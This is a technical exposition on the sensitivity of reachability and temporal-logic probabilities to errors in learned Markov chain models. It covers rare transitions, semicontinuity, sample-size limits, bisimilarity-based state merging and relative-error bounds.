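Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same "total variance" idea to prove an error bound that doesn't assume small errors. They estimate transition probabilities by counting transitions in recorded runs, and treat simulator data as a special case, where the bound is √(H/n) up to logarithmic factors. Choosing the best policy in the learned model adds an error of about SH/n, which is smaller than √(H/n) once n exceeds S²H.

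### Horizon-free results since 2021

*Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2022) removed the exponential dependence on the number of states for learners that can't choose where to start. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the leading term to SA/α², the least that any algorithm can achieve. The leading term is the same for a contextual bandit, a problem in which each run lasts a single step.

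In the analysis by Zhou and colleagues, one estimated row of transition probabilities has to work for H different sets of values, one for each number of steps left. Checking each set separately adds a factor of log H, and allowing for every possible set adds a factor of S. The best achievable value from each state never falls as the number of steps left increases, so rounding the values to a grid with spacing g leaves at most 1 + S/g different sets, regardless of H.

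The table compares the main results for learning by acting, including a 2020 algorithm by Zhang and co-authors, whose bound still has a log H factor, and a 2023 result by Li and Yang. The table leaves out constants and other logarithmic factors.

| Year | Runs needed | With S = 10, A = 2, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | (SA/α² + S²A/α) × log H | 4,000 × log H |
| 2022 | S⁹A³/α² | 800 billion |
| 2023 | S²A/α² + S⁹A³/α | 80 billion |
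| 2026 | SA/α² + S⁸A³/α | 8 billion |
| Lower limit | SA/α² | 2,000 |

At a horizon of a million steps, log H is about 14, so the 2020 bound is by far the smallest for any realistic problem. The main question Zhou and colleagues leave open is whether the S⁸A³ term can be removed.

Other work goes beyond small tables of states. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies MDPs with a compact linear description, where the number of features replaces the number of states. Wang and colleagues show that when the learner picks from a finite set of candidate models using recorded data, the standard method of choosing the best-fitting models has an error bound that does not depend on H. The bound also shrinks as the variance of the outcome falls, so a policy that almost always succeeds takes less data to learn.

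### Where the argument stops working

The transition probabilities must stay the same throughout the run. A controller that wears out has a different failure rate at each age, so a run of H steps can involve up to H rows of transition probabilities to learn instead of one. According to Ren and colleagues, this increases the number of samples needed to find a good policy by a factor of H.

For the errors to cancel, they must also come from random sampling. If the simulator has the wrong failure rate, taking more samples per state only gives a more precise estimate of that wrong rate, and the error can grow as fast as the worst-case linear bound allows.

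The limit of 1 on total reward causes no problems for reachability, but it does for other quantities. For example, uptime over 1,000 steps must be divided by 1,000 to meet the limit, so an error of 0.1 after rescaling is an error of 100 steps of uptime.

Finally, the horizon must be finite, because n has to grow with H and no fixed n covers every horizon. For a particular chain, the largest expected number of visits to any state can replace H in the formula for the standard error. The drone flies for ten minutes on average and crashes with probability 0.2, so 1,000 observed minutes give a standard error of √(10 × 0.16/1,000) = 0.04. The error of 0.042 in the drone's learned model was therefore typical. But the expected number of visits depends on the unknown transition probabilities, and without further information about the chain it can be arbitrarily large.

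## A waiting state with two very rare exits: when unbounded reachability jumps

Suppose a system waits in one state. At each step it moves to "failure" with probability a, moves to "safe" with probability b, and otherwise keeps waiting. Failure and safe are both absorbing. The probability x of ever failing satisfies x = (1 − a − b)x + a, so

x = a/(a + b)

The probability of eventual failure depends only on the ratio of a to b. If both are 0.000001, the system waits 500,000 steps on average and then fails with probability 0.5, the same probability as when both are 0.1.

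The long wait makes the failure probability very sensitive to errors. If a learned model has a = 0.0000015 and b = 0.0000005, its row error is only 0.000001, but the failure probability is 0.75. If the learner never sees the exit to failure and leaves it out, the row error is 0.000002 and the failure probability is 0. Leaving out the exit to safe instead gives a failure probability of 1.

Over a horizon of H steps, the failure probability is a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^H), and the same errors matter much less when H is small:

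| Horizon | True system | Model with a too high and b too low | Model without the exit to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.091 | 0.136 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.432 | 0.648 | 0 |
| Unbounded | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

### The missing limit

As a and b shrink to zero together, the failure probability can approach any number from 0 to 1, so it has no limit. If a = b, it stays at 1/2, and if a = 3b, it stays at 3/4. If b = a², it is 1/(1 + a), which approaches 1. If a = b², it is b/(1 + b), which approaches 0. When a and b are both exactly zero, the system waits forever and the failure probability is 0.

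If only one exit vanishes, the probability does not jump. With b fixed at 0.000001, a/(a + b) falls steeply but continuously to 0 as a shrinks to 0. The jump happens only when both exits vanish, because the waiting state then becomes absorbing. *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Winkler, Junges and colleagues, 2019) gives the same explanation for chains in general: removing a transition can create a new trap from which the target is out of reach. It also shows that the probability never jumps in a chain without loops, because runs end after a limited number of steps and the unbounded probability is therefore a bounded one.

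A single exit is enough to make a reachability probability jump from 0 to 1. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares a state that shows heads forever with a coin that lands on tails with probability ε at each toss. The coin eventually lands on tails with probability 1 if ε is positive, however small, and never does if ε is zero.

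This matters when model checkers use the standard shortcut of merging states that behave identically to shrink a model. If the estimate of ε is zero, the tool merges the coin with the state that always shows heads. Fatmi and colleagues propose a stricter test for merging, based on running the chain from both states side by side. The two runs' random moves can be linked in any way that leaves each run's own probabilities unchanged, and the states pass if some such link brings both runs into the same state with probability 1. The test took less than a minute on 152 of 170 models. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) then proved that identically behaving states pass this test if and only if they stay nearly alike under every small enough change in the transition probabilities.

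### Why the jump goes only one way

Let P be the table of transition probabilities, x(P) the unbounded reachability probability, and x_H(P) the probability of reaching the target within H steps. x_H(P) is the sum of finitely many path probabilities, each a product of entries of P, so it is continuous in P. It never decreases as H grows, and its limit is x(P), so x(P) is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the H-step probabilities.

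Now pick any small margin η. Some horizon H is long enough that x_H(P) is above x(P) − η/2. Because x_H is continuous, every chain P′ close enough to P has x_H(P′) above x_H(P) − η/2. Since x(P′) is at least x_H(P′), it follows that

x(P′) > x(P) − η

A small change in P can raise the unbounded reachability probability by a large amount, but a small enough change can't lower it much. Mathematicians call a function with this property lower semicontinuous. The proof holds even if P′ has transitions that P lacks or lacks transitions that P has.

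To use the result, let P be the learned model and P′ the true system. Even when the row error is tiny, the true reachability probability may be far above the model's, as it is when the model has no exits and the true system has two. But it can't be far below the model's if the row error is small enough.

This is bad news if the target is a failure, because a computed failure probability of 0 may be badly wrong however small the row error is. If the target is a goal, the result helps. The linear bound Hε/2 from the leaking controller quantifies the result by showing that the true probability is at least x_H(P) − Hε/2 for every H. Suppose the exit with probability a leads to a goal, and the model has a = b = 0.000001 and a row error of at most 0.00000001. With H = 2.5 million, the true chance of reaching the goal is at least 0.497 − 0.0125, or about 0.484. With a row error of 0.000001, the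 best lower bound from any H is only 0.077, so the row error may have to be very small for the bound to be useful.

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) gives a sharper result for goals that the model reaches with probability 1. Its certificate assigns each state a non-negative number that must fall on average by at least some fixed amount at every step outside the goal. Such a certificate exists exactly when the system reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. One choice is the expected number of steps to the goal, which falls on average by 1 per step. If B is its largest value in the learned model and η is the total error over all rows, using the true probabilities changes the average fall by at most Bη, so the certificate remains valid in the true system if η is below 1/B.

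Akshay and colleagues tested this condition on seven models. It failed on three, but the certificate remained valid on all seven. On a model with 100 states, one rare transition raised B to 10,667, and the condition failed by a factor of about 100.

An engineer can sometimes use the goal bound to limit a failure probability. If safe is truly absorbing, the system can't both reach it and fail, so the failure probability is at most 1 minus the probability of reaching safe. For example, in the model without the exit to failure, b is 0.000001 and the system always ends up safe. With a row error of at most 0.00000001, the true system reaches safe with probability at least 0.968, so it fails with probability at most 0.032. This bound may not hold if the true system has an unmodelled move from safe to failure.

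The model can also overestimate the failure probability. If the true system waits forever, a model with two equally unlikely exits gives a failure probability of 0.5 instead of 0. Plain counting can't cause this error because impossible moves are never observed. But a learner that adds a small count to every conceivable move can assign positive probability to exits that don't exist.

Winkler and colleagues extend semicontinuity to MDPs, for both the highest and the lowest reachability probability over all policies. As a result, a worst case may not exist. Suppose b = a² and a can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The failure probability approaches 1 as a approaches 0, but it never equals 1, and at a = 0 it drops to 0, so no value of a is the most dangerous.

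### Known support and unlimited slope

If the support is fixed, the jumps disappear. The undecided states are then the same in every model, and the equation x = Qx + b from the first section (where b is a vector) has exactly one solution in each. By Cramer's rule, each component of the solution is a ratio of two polynomials in the transition probabilities, and the denominator, det(I − Q), is never zero. The reachability probability is therefore a continuous rational function of the transition probabilities, as a/(a + b) is when both exits exist.

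Continuity places no limit on how steep the function is. The slope of a/(a + b) with respect to a is b/(a + b)². When a = b, this is 1/(4a), or 250,000 at a = 0.000001, and it grows without limit as a shrinks. Suppose an engineer knows that both exits exist and has a model with a row error of only one in a billion. If the exits have true probabilities of one in a trillion, the model's failure probability can still be almost anything between 0 and 1. (The case of the AI agent shows how to compute a bound on the slope from data.)

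### What the learner must know

Two systems each start in a waiting state. The first stays there forever, and the second moves to failure with probability one in a trillion per step and has no other exit. The chance of ever failing is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A learner that watches either system for a billion steps has at least a 99.9% chance of seeing no exit. If it sees none, it must give the same answer for both systems, and that answer will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the exit could be even rarer.

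*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) states that no finite amount of data can in general give a PAC guarantee for unbounded reachability unless the learner knows either the support or a lower bound p_min on every positive transition probability. A PAC guarantee is a promise that an estimate is within a stated error with at least a stated probability. Akshay and colleagues prove a similar result for their certificates. No sample size based only on the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence is enough to learn a correct certificate, or even to check a proposed one.

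Estimating bounded properties requires neither assumption. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (2015) points out that watching complete runs of a Markov chain is enough to estimate the chance of reaching a state within 1,000 steps. For unbounded properties, the paper's algorithm needs to know p_min, but not the number of states or which transitions exist.

With p_min, a learner can work out how long to look for a missing transition. A transition with probability at least p_min stays unseen in n independent visits to its state with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n·p_min). This is no more than δ if

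n ≥ ln(1/δ)/p_min

For δ = 0.01, that is about 4,600 visits if p_min = 0.001 and 4.6 million if p_min = 0.000001. To have the same confidence for 1,000 transitions at once, the learner can divide δ by 1,000, which raises 4,600 visits to only about 11,500. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) uses the slightly sharper count ln δ/ln(1 − p_min) to decide when a set of states and actions probably has no exit.

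A lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities also limits the slope. If every undecided state has a path of at most D steps out of the undecided region, the system leaves within D steps with probability at least p_min^D. The argument Akshay and colleagues use to bound the expected time to reach a goal then gives an average of at most D/p_min^D undecided steps. For a waiting state with D = 1 and p_min = 0.001, this limit is 1,000 steps, so a row error of 0.0001 changes the answer by at most 0.05. But if D is 10 and p_min is 0.1, the limit is 100 billion steps, and the bound is useless for any realistic error. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the amount of data a learner needs must grow exponentially with D.

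An engineer who knows only the support can't fix the number of samples in advance, because the exits could be arbitrarily rare. But the learner can keep sampling until its upper and lower limits on the reachability probability are close enough, as Kueffner and colleagues do. They use intervals that remain valid however often the learner checks them. They warn that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen beforehand, and that most earlier methods wrongly keep recomputing one until it is narrow enough.

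### Are these assumptions realistic?

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that parameters such as p_min are typically unknown. In stage k, their algorithm guesses that p_min is 1/2^k and collects enough data to find a good policy if the guess is right. For exits with probability 0.000001, the guess is low enough from stage 20 onwards. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually chooses only optimal policies, but nobody can tell from the data when it has reached that point.

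The algorithm did much better in practice than this suggests. On nine standard benchmarks, it settled on the final policy at a median of stage 2, when its assumed lower bound on positive probabilities was still 1/4. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the bounds on the reachability probability began to tighten only around stage 16, so finding a good policy can take much less data than proving how good it is.

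Whether p_min or the support is easier to obtain depends on the system. Kueffner and colleagues note that chemists usually have bounds on reaction rates, which makes p_min reasonable. For component error rates, a lower bound is hard to justify, but designers may know which errors can occur. Some methods use both assumptions. For example, *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) takes the support as given, and its implementation also assumes a minimum probability of 0.00001 when calculating how reliably the learner can reach each state. The exits in this case have a tenth of that minimum probability.

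For a safety check, the designers' list of possible transitions is usually easier to defend than a guess at p_min. But the list covers only the failures someone thought of, and the calculation can't reveal any that were missed.

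## Two coins tossed forever: which temporal-logic probabilities survive a small bias

An engineer models a coin as fair, but the real coin lands on tails with probability 0.52. Both are Markov chains with two states, heads and tails, and each toss is a move to one of them. The row error is 0.04. The supports are equal, so a missing transition can't explain a jump. The tossing never ends, so the engineer asks about patterns in the results instead of whether the coin reaches a target.

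### Patterns in a run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing patterns in a single endless run. Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025), in *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains*, build its formulas from state labels, "and", "not" and two time operators. "Next A" means that A holds one step later. "A until B" means that B holds at some point and A holds at every step before it. "Eventually B" is short for "true until B", and "always A" means that "not A" never happens. Reaching a target is an "eventually" formula, one of the simplest LTL properties.

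| LTL formula | Meaning | Fair coin | Real coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails and next tails | The first two tosses are tails | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Always eventually tails | Tails comes up infinitely often | 1 | 1 |
| Not (heads and next heads) until (tails and next tails) | Two tails in a row come before two heads in a row | 0.5 | 0.533 |

### Why a single formula has a continuous probability

If an error preserves the support, the probability of any one LTL formula changes continuously with the transition probabilities. The proof turns the formula into a reachability problem.

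To follow the race between two tails and two heads, a program that reads the tosses one by one only has to store the last result and whether either pair has appeared. A program like this, with finite memory, is called an automaton. Every LTL formula has a deterministic automaton, whose next memory state depends only on its current memory state and the next label. Whether a run satisfies the formula depends only on which memory states the automaton visits infinitely often.

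When the coin and the automaton run together, the pair of coin state and automaton memory also follows a Markov chain, called the product. Its transitions have the same probabilities as the coin's, so the row error is still 0.04.

With probability 1, a finite Markov chain enters a closed recurrent class, a set of states that it never leaves and in which it visits every state infinitely often. That class determines whether the run satisfies the formula, so the formula's probability is the probability of reaching a "good" class.

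The support, meaning the set of transitions with nonzero probability, determines which sets of states are closed recurrent classes. An error that preserves the support therefore leaves the target unchanged, and reachability probabilities are continuous in the transition probabilities when the support is fixed.

The product also gives the size of the error. With a fair coin, the race takes three tosses on average. The usual bound, ε/2 times the expected number of undecided steps, is therefore 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, while the actual error is 0.033.

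If the error changes the support, an LTL probability can jump up or down. A small error can't suddenly lower a reachability probability by much, but it can sharply lower the probability of a negated reachability property, such as "always heads", which means never reaching tails. That probability is 1 for a coin that never lands on tails, but 0 for one that lands on tails once in a trillion tosses on average.

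The proof extends to the best policy in an MDP. In the product, some policy that picks a fixed action in each state achieves the highest probability of satisfying the formula, and there are only finitely many such policies. Each one turns the product into a Markov chain with a fixed support, so its probability of satisfying the formula is continuous in the transition probabilities. The highest probability is the maximum of these finitely many continuous functions, so it is continuous too. The best policy may still change abruptly, but only where two policies are equally good.

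### Counting tails

Continuity for each formula doesn't mean that one small row error is safe for all formulas. One example is the formula "at least 51% of the first n tosses are tails", which needs only "and", "not" and "next" because it can be written as a finite list of acceptable opening sequences.

| Tosses n | Fair coin | Real coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 98% |
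| 100,000 | Less than one in a billion | Almost 100% |

In 10,000 tosses, the fair coin gives 5,000 tails on average with a standard deviation of 50, so 5,100 tails is two standard deviations above average. The real coin gives 5,200 tails on average, so 5,100 is two standard deviations below its average.

With a smaller bias, the engineer needs more tosses to tell the coins apart. If the real coin lands on tails with probability 0.502, the engineer can set the threshold at 50.1% and count a million tosses, and the probabilities are again 2% and 98%. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2016) use this kind of event in *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* to show that the total variation distance between the endless runs of the two coins is 1 for any bias, however small.

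Each formula's probability is still continuous in the transition probabilities, but the product grows with n. For n = 10,000, the automaton has to count heads and tails, which gives about 25 million undecided combinations. With the fair coin, the outcome stays open for about 9,800 tosses on average. The earlier bound is then 196, which is vacuous because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Since n can be any number, no row error above zero is small enough for every formula.

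The error grows more slowly here than it did for the leaking controller. The probability of any event that depends only on the first 100 tosses differs by at most about 0.16 between the coins, although the overlap bound is 0.87. An observer who sees a single failure knows that a controller isn't perfect. But either coin can produce any sequence, so an observer has to count tails, and at first random variation in the count obscures the bias.

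The continuity proof depends on the automaton's finite memory. Fatmi and colleagues suggest keeping a score that rises by one for tails and falls by one for heads. With a fair coin, the score keeps swinging between ever higher and ever lower values, while any bias towards tails makes it tend to infinity. The property "from some point on, the score stays above zero" therefore has probability 0 for the fair coin and 1 for the biased one, so its probability is discontinuous in the bias even though the support is fixed. LTL can't express this property, because keeping the score takes unlimited memory.

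### No learner is accurate for every LTL formula

It follows that no learner can use a finite amount of data to guarantee a model that is accurate for every LTL formula.

Suppose the true coin is fair. A fixed number of tosses has finitely many possible results, so the learner can produce only finitely many models, and the tails probability in every wrong model differs from 0.5 by at least some d > 0. If n is large enough, the formula "the share of tails in the first n tosses is within d/2 of 0.5" has a true probability close to 1, but a probability close to 0 in every wrong model. The learner can avoid this error only by getting the tails probability exactly right, which it can't do for every possible coin.

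Daca and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably estimate the total variation distance between two unknown chains from simulated runs, even given a lower bound on the positive transition probabilities. They find an exception when the transition probabilities have finite precision. For example, if the engineer knows that the tails probability is a whole-number percentage, enough tosses will identify it exactly with high confidence.

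The impossibility theorem is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because an engineer usually checks a few formulas with known horizons. For the 10,000-toss formula, a million sampled tosses give a standard error of at most about 5 percentage points. The danger lies in reusing the same model for longer and longer horizons without collecting more data. (Formulas with no finite horizon have the same problem as unbounded reachability. According to *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), no sample size fixed in advance works for them in all environments, and the learners surveyed in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) need similar extra knowledge or a simulator.)

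Another option is to give less weight to later tosses. Banse and colleagues study a distance that, for chains with two labels, takes the largest difference in probability over events in the first i tosses, multiplies it by 1/2^i, and sums over all i. The distance between the fair coin and the real one is only 0.023, and it shrinks to zero with the bias. But it gives a weak guarantee about any particular horizon. The difference over the first k tosses is at most 2^(k−1) times the distance, and this bound exceeds 1 from the seventh toss onwards.

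### Why CTL path properties are easier

Whether a computation tree logic (CTL) formula is true in a state depends only on which transitions have nonzero probability, because CTL describes which runs are possible, not how likely they are. For example, "every run reaches tails" is false for both coins because an endless run of heads is possible, even though its probability is zero.

A CTL path property applies one time operator to CTL formulas, as in "A until B". A learner can try to estimate the probability of such a property. Unlike with LTL, a learner that knows the support can guarantee accuracy for all of these properties at once.

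A and B each pick out a set of states. Each state counts as B, as A but not B, or as neither, so a chain with m states has at most 3^m different "until" properties, which is 59,049 for ten states. It also has at most 2^m different "next" properties, and "always A" has the same probability as staying in A until the chain reaches a state from which A can never fail. An engineer can therefore write infinitely many formulas, but they describe only finitely many events. Each event's probability varies continuously with the transition probabilities, so all of them are accurate if the row error is small enough.

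The largest difference between the two coins' probabilities over all CTL path properties is 0.02. These properties can't express a running count of tails. If the engineer added counters for heads and tails to the model's states, "5,100 tails" would be an ordinary CTL target, but the chain would have millions of states and the large difference between the coins would return.

### Thresholds in PCTL

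Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "some run" and "every run" with conditions on probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.9". *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings* (2025) points out that PCTL has infinitely many operators, because the threshold can be any rational number.

A threshold can turn a tiny change in probability into a change of truth value. "The next toss is tails with probability above 0.5" is false for the fair coin and true for any coin biased towards tails. The path property "eventually, the next toss is tails with probability above 0.5" nests this formula, and its probability jumps from 0 for the fair coin to 1 for a coin with a bias of one in a billion towards tails. The probabilities of path properties built from PCTL formulas can therefore be discontinuous even when the support is known.

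The threshold "above 0" causes a different problem. "The drone eventually crashes with probability above 0" is false if the model lacks the crash transition, and true if the model includes it with a probability of one in a trillion. Knowing the support does help here, because the support of a finite chain determines whether the chain can reach a target and whether it does so with probability 1.

For other thresholds, an engineer can compare the distance to the threshold with the error bound. The drone's computed crash probability was 0.158, the true probability was 0.2, and the engineer's bound on the error was 0.053. If the drone may crash with probability at most 0.18, the learned model meets the requirement even though the real drone doesn't. But the threshold is within 0.053 of the computed probability, so the engineer should report that the model isn't accurate enough to determine whether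 the drone meets the requirement.

### Merging states that look alike

Model checkers shrink a model by merging bisimilar states, which have the same label and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Two fair coins in one model are bisimilar, but not if one has a slight bias.

The bisimilarity distance between two states compares a run from each, with the runs' random moves linked as in the stricter merging test for the waiting-state case. It is the smallest achievable probability that the runs ever show different labels at the same step.

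If a fair coin and a coin with tails probability 0.52 are coupled so that they agree as often as possible, both land on heads with probability 0.48, both land on tails with probability 0.50, and they land on different sides with probability 0.02. Over endless tosses they are certain to differ eventually, so the distance is 1. The pair acts like a waiting state whose only exit leads to disagreement. With no bias there is no exit, so the distance is 0.

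The distance doesn't jump if both coins stop in a shared final state at the first tails. The pair then has a second exit, with probability 0.50, to the state where both have stopped. The distance is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.038, and it shrinks smoothly to zero as the bias does.

This is why robust bisimilarity, the stricter test of Fatmi and colleagues, requires the linked runs to meet, after which they can stay together. The algorithm starts with all bisimilar pairs. It works backwards from pairs of identical states to find and remove every pair that can't reach a pair of identical states through the remaining pairs. It then removes more pairs until the rest form a consistent set of merges, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The running time grows at most with the sixth power of the number of states.

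The stricter test made a large difference for some standard benchmarks and almost none for others:

| Benchmark | Original states | After ordinary merging | After robust merging | Time for robust merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer protocol (brp) | 5,192 | 16 | 2,765 | 103 seconds |
| Anonymity protocol (crowds) | 111,294 | 81 | 38,770 | 49 minutes |
| Oscillators | 6,436 | 5,148 | 5,149 | 0.1 seconds |
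| Set isolation | 8,196 | 19 | 27 | 22 seconds |

On ten of the 170 models, the robust algorithm ran out of memory.

For the first two models, merging bisimilar states still doesn't change the probability of any LTL formula in the learned model, so ordinary merging adds no error of its own. The risk comes from treating the merged states as interchangeable in the real system, for example by testing one component and assuming the result also holds for the other.

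The 2026 paper on continuity by Fatmi and colleagues extends the test to states that are not bisimilar. If the distance between two states is d, it is continuous exactly when some link brings the runs into the same state with probability 1 − d. The runs then have no chance of staying apart forever while showing the same labels. If they do have such a chance, a tiny error can let them reach different labels. In one example, this raises the distance from 0.25 to 0.75. The distance was continuous for 95% of state pairs in a 57-state oscillator model, but for 17% in a 77-state version of the anonymity protocol.

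Both tests allow for errors that add transitions, which is too cautious if the engineer knows which transitions are possible. In *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) instead look for states that remain exactly equivalent whatever the probabilities of the existing transitions. They prove that if two states stay equivalent under all sufficiently small changes to these probabilities, they stay equivalent under all larger ones too.

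This is because the equivalence can't depend on the probabilities. Two different states are equivalent in this sense only if they have the same label and every possible next state of one is equivalent to every possible next state of the other. Either their runs show the same labels until they meet, or both states always produce the same endless sequence of labels. Two fair coins aren't equivalent, because one can land on heads while the other lands on tails.

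This condition is strict, but it still allows a lot of merging. On 151 benchmark models with up to 14 million states, it gave the same reduced model as ordinary bisimilarity for half of them, and it was usually as fast or faster.

Neither test is always stricter than the other. Two separate states that show heads forever pass the perturbation test but fail the robust one, because an added transition could make one of them show tails. Two states that move to the same heads state or the same tails state, each with probability 1/2, pass the robust test because their runs can meet after one step. They fail the perturbation test because a small error in one row makes their behaviour slightly different. The perturbation test is the better choice for an engineer who is sure which transitions are possible and wants merges that hold exactly in the real system. The robust test is more suitable if transitions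 may be missing and small differences in behaviour are acceptable.

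## A random walk between goal and failure: condition numbers and relative-error bounds

When the support is known, an unbounded reachability probability is continuous in the transition probabilities, but it can still be very sensitive to errors in them, even when no transition is rare. Suppose the man on the street now walks a longer street, with corners numbered 0 to N, where N is even. He starts at corner N/2 and stops when he reaches corner N, the goal, or corner 0, which counts as failure. At every corner in between, he steps up with probability p and down with probability 1 − p.

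An engineer's model has p = 0.50, so the chance of reaching the goal is 50% for every N. If p is really 0.51, the true chance depends heavily on N:

| N | Average steps in the model | True chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 60% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | All but 2 in a billion |

### The slope N/2

Let x_i be the probability of reaching the goal from corner i. One step later the man is at corner i + 1 or i − 1, so x_i = p·x_(i+1) + (1 − p)·x_(i−1). Rearranging gives

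p(x_(i+1) − x_i) = (1 − p)(x_i − x_(i−1))

Each gap between neighbouring corners is thus (1 − p)/p times the gap just below it. The gaps in the lower half of the street add up to x, the probability of reaching the goal from the middle. Every gap in the upper half is ((1 − p)/p)^(N/2) times the gap N/2 corners below it. All the gaps together add up to 1, so

x = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^(N/2))

The odds of success, x/(1 − x), are then (p/(1 − p))^(N/2). For p = 1/2 + d with small d, p/(1 − p) is about 1 + 4d, the odds are about 1 + 2Nd, and x is about 1/2 + Nd/2.

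The slope N/2 is a condition number, the ratio of the output error to a small input error. Estimates based on it are accurate only while Nd is small. With d = 0.01, the estimated probability of reaching the goal is correct at 60% for N = 20, but for N = 100 it is 100% instead of 88%.

A condition number is also specific to one chain. With N = 100 and p = 0.60, the man fails in about 1.6 runs in a billion. Raising p to 0.61 barely changes his chance of success but makes failure eight times less likely, so the error in the failure probability is tiny in absolute terms but large in relative terms.

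### Many steps with little at stake

The exact error identity gives the same slope. A fair walk's squared distance from its starting point grows by 1 per step on average, and it is (N/2)² at the end, so the walk lasts N²/4 steps on average. From corner i, a fair walk reaches the goal with probability i/N, so the two possible next corners differ by 2/N. Moving probability d from the downward step to the upward step adds 2d/N per visit, and

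N²/4 × 2d/N = Nd/2

The worst-case bound, ε/2 times the expected number of steps, assumes that the chance of success differs by 1 between the two possible next corners, when it actually differs by 2/N. Here ε/2 = d, so the bound is dN²/4, which is N/2 times the actual error when the error is small. With N = 1,000 and d = 0.00001, the chance of success changes by half a percentage point. The bound is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

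The example also depends on every corner having the same error. A fair walk that starts in the middle visits each corner, on average, a number of times equal to that corner's distance from the nearer end. If the errors at different corners are independent, with standard deviation d, they partly cancel, and the standard error of the answer is about d√(N/3). With 2,500 samples per corner, d is 0.01, so for N = 100 the standard error is 6 percentage points, whereas a shared error of 0.01 changes the answer by 38 percentage points.

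If the engineer knows that p is the same everywhere, pooling the samples from all 99 corners lowers the standard error slightly further, to 5 points.

### The tree formula

The waiting state with two rare exits had an unlimited slope, but its learned model had large relative errors, with one exit probability 50% too high and the other 50% too low. Bounds based on relative error can avoid the unlimited slope.

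They rest on a formula by Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, which Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, applies to verification. Draw one arrow out of each undecided state, along a transition that the chain can make. Keep only the drawings without loops, and give each one a weight, the product of the probabilities on its arrows. The probability of reaching the target from state s is then

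(total weight of drawings whose arrows lead from s to the target) / (total weight of all drawings)

On the original street, with corners 0 to 4, three corners need an arrow. Of the eight possible drawings, four have a loop, such as an upward arrow at corner 1 and a downward arrow at corner 2. The other four are:

| Corner 1 | Corner 2 | Corner 3 | Weight | Corner 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
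| Down | Down | Down | (1 − p)³ | Home |
| Down | Down | Up | (1 − p)²p | Home |
| Down | Up | Up | (1 − p)p² | Bar |
| Up | Up | Up | p³ | Bar |

For p = 0.5 all four weights are equal, so the man reaches the bar with probability 1/2. For p = 0.51 the formula gives 0.52, consistent with the slope N/2 = 2.

Cramer's rule gives the answer as a ratio of two polynomials, and by the tree formula both can be written without minus signs. For the waiting state, the denominator in Cramer's rule is 1 − (1 − a − b), where 1 − a − b is the probability of staying put. This simplifies to a + b. Nam and Gunawardena (2026), in *Algebraic formulas for first-passage times of Markov processes in the linear framework*, derive the same kind of formula for continuous-time processes. They point out that all coefficients are positive whole numbers because the polynomials count drawings.

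The lack of minus signs matters because subtracting two nearly equal numbers can turn a small relative error into a huge one, while adding positive numbers can't. But the formula is more useful for proofs than for computation, because the number of drawings grows very quickly with the size of the model.

### A bound without a horizon

Suppose both models have the same support, and every learned probability lies between 1/r and r times the true one. With n undecided states, each weight is a product of n probabilities, so it is right within a factor rⁿ. A sum of positive weights is then also right within rⁿ. The reachability probability is a ratio of two such sums, so

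x/r^(2n) ≤ x̂ ≤ r^(2n)·x

The relative bound doesn't include the horizon or the expected number of steps. It also doesn't include the probability of staying put, because an arrow from a state to itself is a loop. If the man stood still 99.9% of the time, his walk would take 1,000 times as long. The worst-case bound for a given row error would be 1,000 times larger, but the relative bound would stay the same.

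The bound is stronger when it applies to the odds of reaching the target instead of the probability. Let A be the total weight of the drawings that lead from s to the target, and B the total weight of those that lead elsewhere. The odds are A/B. Each sum is accurate to within a factor of rⁿ, so the odds are accurate to within a factor of r^(2n), and a bound on the odds never gives a probability above 1. The waiting-state example has one undecided state and r = 2, so the odds can change by a factor of at most 4. They actually changed by a factor of 3. The bound would still be 4 if the exits had probabilities of one in a trillion.

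On the walk, n is N − 1. The table starts from the fair model and compares three upper limits on the true chance of success:

| N | True p | True chance | Limit from r^(2n)·x | Limit from the odds | Limit from row error and expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.510 | 0.540 | 0.519 | 0.600 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.599 | Above 1 | 0.683 | Above 1 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 0.550 | 0.743 | 0.598 | Above 1 |
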